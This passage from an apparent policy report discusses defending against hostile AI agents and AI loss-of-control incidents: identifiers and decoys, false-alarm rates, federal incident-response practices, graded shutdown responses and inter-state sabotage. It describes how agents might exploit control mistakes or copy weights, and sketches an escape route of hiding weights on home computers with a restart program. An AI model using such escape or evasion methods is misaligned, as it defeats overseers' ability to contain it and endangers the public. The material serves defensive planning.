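Identifiers and decoys show each organisation only its own part of an attack. An international exchange would combine alerts from AI developers, cloud companies and others, so that they could recognise an attack spread across several organisations. A common format would make the alerts quicker to compare.

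### False alarms and privacy

Suppose a large cloud company handles 10 million agent sessions a day, of which 100 are hostile. Its detector flags 95 per cent of the hostile sessions and 0.1 per cent of the others. Now suppose 90 per cent of the innocent sessions carry valid identifiers, and the company examines only sessions without one. Finally, suppose half the hostile agents open a decoy, and 10 innocent agents open one by mistake.

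| Method | Hostile sessions flagged | Innocent sessions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on all sessions | 95 | 10,000 | 1% |
| Detector on sessions without an identifier | 95 | 1,000 | 9% |
| The same, but 20 hostile agents have stolen identifiers | 76 | 1,000 | 7% |
| Decoy | 50 | 10 | 83% |

Identifiers remove most of the false alarms, but the company then overlooks any attacker who steals one. Decoys are the most accurate method here, though they miss half the attackers. Blocking every session without an identifier would stop 80 of the 100 hostile sessions if the other 20 had stolen identifiers, but it would also block a million innocent sessions every day.

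Defending agents probably need more autonomy for interdiction than for hardening, because interdiction has to work while an attack is under way. Mittelsteadt and colleagues, however, expect that fixing flaws at human speed will also become too slow. A false positive does more harm when the response is automatic, because nobody checks it before the system acts. Li and Zhu (2025), in *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, propose that defending agents handle routine responses themselves and refer uncertain or high-impact cases to people.

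Identifiers can also reduce the privacy of people whose agents do nothing wrong. If an agent shows the same identifier everywhere, anyone who combines the records can see which bank, clinic and government office its owner has dealt with. The NSA's bulk collection of telephone records raised a similar concern.

Giving an agent a different identifier for each service would better protect its owner's privacy. The registry could record which identifiers belong to the same agent and reveal this only under a court order. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues want organisations to trace attacks by comparing identifiers, and using a different one for each service would slow that down. They recommend investing in privacy-preserving technology to support identifiers.

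Checking cloud customers raises a similar problem. A high threshold for checks affects only a few large customers, mostly companies. Lowering it enough to catch small criminal operations would require many ordinary developers and researchers to hand over identity documents, which could leak. Criminals could use stolen documents or rent from providers that don't check identity. Hardening avoids most of these problems.

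### What federal agencies advise developers

Developers can stop their own agents that misbehave without monitoring the public. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, published in October 2026 by NIST (the federal standards agency), NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test highly capable agents. They cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting.

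The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent, without instruction from anyone, takes significant actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. They count an action as instructed if an outsider tricked the agent into it. They also ask companies to prepare for near-misses, which can reveal a weak control before it fails.

Much of the advice applies hardening in reverse, to keep an agent in rather than an attacker out. Companies should give each agent only the access it needs, limit communication between agents and, where possible, restrict agents to approved network addresses reached through a monitored gateway. They should pay particular attention to any route by which an agent could copy a model's weights. The agencies tell companies to assume that agents will frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls.

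Companies should also decide in advance how to respond to particular situations, enforce those decisions automatically and be able to stop an agent quickly. After an incident, they should check that their containment works before restarting. They should notify the government and anyone affected, and share information publicly.

*Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the agencies want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project, and that they warn against relying solely on AI to monitor AI. Yet METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that leading companies rely almost entirely on AI for this monitoring, because their tests produce too much data for people to read. If the monitor and the agent share a weakness, the two layers of defence may fail together.

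CISA gave similar advice to organisations under attack in December. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) reports that the agency urged tighter access controls and advance authorisation. An attack that takes minutes may be over before a manager can approve disconnecting a system.

### Graded responses to loss of control

Developers' own controls may fail. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) considers how governments could respond when AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly but still possible. The proposed responses depend on how severe the incident is and whether the AI is deliberately resisting.

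| Class | If the AI is resisting human control | If the cause is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against it | Automatic off switches, points where a person must approve the next step |
| 1 | Shutting down networks, denying it computing power, acting with other countries | Emergency shutdown orders, dividing national networks |
| 2 | Shutting down critical infrastructure, including power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links across borders |

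Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. For accidents, such as AI systems reacting to each other too fast for people to intervene, Gruetzemacher recommends circuit-breakers. These stop activity automatically and are easy to reset, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall sharply. Against a resisting AI, officials would apply progressively stronger measures and keep each in place until they had verified that the threat was gone.

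The strongest measures could do as much harm as the AI. Gruetzemacher expects that a Class 2 shutdown would almost certainly be catastrophic, probably affecting billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. It would make sense only if humanity were about to lose control of its future. Because a false alarm would be so damaging, Gruetzemacher generally advises against automatic triggers for Class 2 shutdowns.

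An AI could survive even a complete shutdown by hiding parts of its weights on many home computers, along with a program that monitors the news and restarts the AI when restrictions seem to be easing. Officials would then have to choose between restoring services too early and leaving people without them.

Preparation can reduce the harm from a shutdown. Gruetzemacher recommends backup power and more secure supplies of food and medicine, which would help after other disasters too. A less harmful shutdown would also be easier to order when needed.

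### Shutting down on uncertain evidence

Gruetzemacher requires extremely high confidence before a Class 2 shutdown, but accepts that officials may not reach it quickly. Governments faced the same problem over Iraq, and the same break-even formula applies. Suppose an escaped AI would do $1 trillion of damage.

| Response | Cost | Chance of averting the damage | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
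| Close one data centre | $0.1 billion | 20% | 0.05% |
| Cut a region's networks | $50 billion | 50% | 10% |
| Shut down its power | $600 billion | 80% | 75% |

Weak evidence can justify closing a data centre, but not shutting down the power. The 75 per cent threshold for a power shutdown is too low, because it comes from comparing the shutdown with doing nothing. A shutdown costs $550 billion more than cutting the networks and prevents at most $300 billion more damage, so cutting the networks would be the better choice even if the threat were certain.

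Officials could also repeat the errors made over Iraq. They could count ten alerts from the same monitoring program as ten sources, when the alerts are closer to one source, as Curveball's many reports were. They could also treat every search that finds no hidden copies of the AI as proof that the copies are well hidden, in which case no evidence could persuade them to restore services. They should decide beforehand how thorough a search must be and what result would end the shutdown.

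Waiting also has dangers. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after an AI escapes when it still depends on computers that defenders can identify. Once it has copies in many places, defenders may have only much more harmful measures left.

The best way to handle both risks is to act early with measures that are easy to reverse. A company can pause an agent, preserve its records and restart it the next day if the alarm was false. Like the weapons inspections in Iraq, the pause allows time to learn more.

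### Sabotage between states

Reversing a mistake is much harder when the suspected AI project belongs to another country. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage they describe ranges from covert cyberattacks that spoil a model's training to air strikes on data centres. They consider it relatively easy to carry out and expect the threat of it to deter states from trying.

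Carrying out the threat would usually be preventive, not preemptive, because the rival would be training a model rather than preparing an attack. A data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one training a commercial model.

Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than the proposal assumes, so a government could miss a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project. RAND analysts Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). Hendrycks and Khoja replied to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025).

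Sabotaging a training run would do far less direct harm than invading Iraq did, so weaker evidence could justify it if the harm ended there. But the targeted state might retaliate, and the states most likely to be involved have nuclear weapons. Sabotage may also achieve little, since the developers can restore a copied model elsewhere. They would then have good reason to hide their next project, which would leave the attacking state with even less evidence to judge it by.
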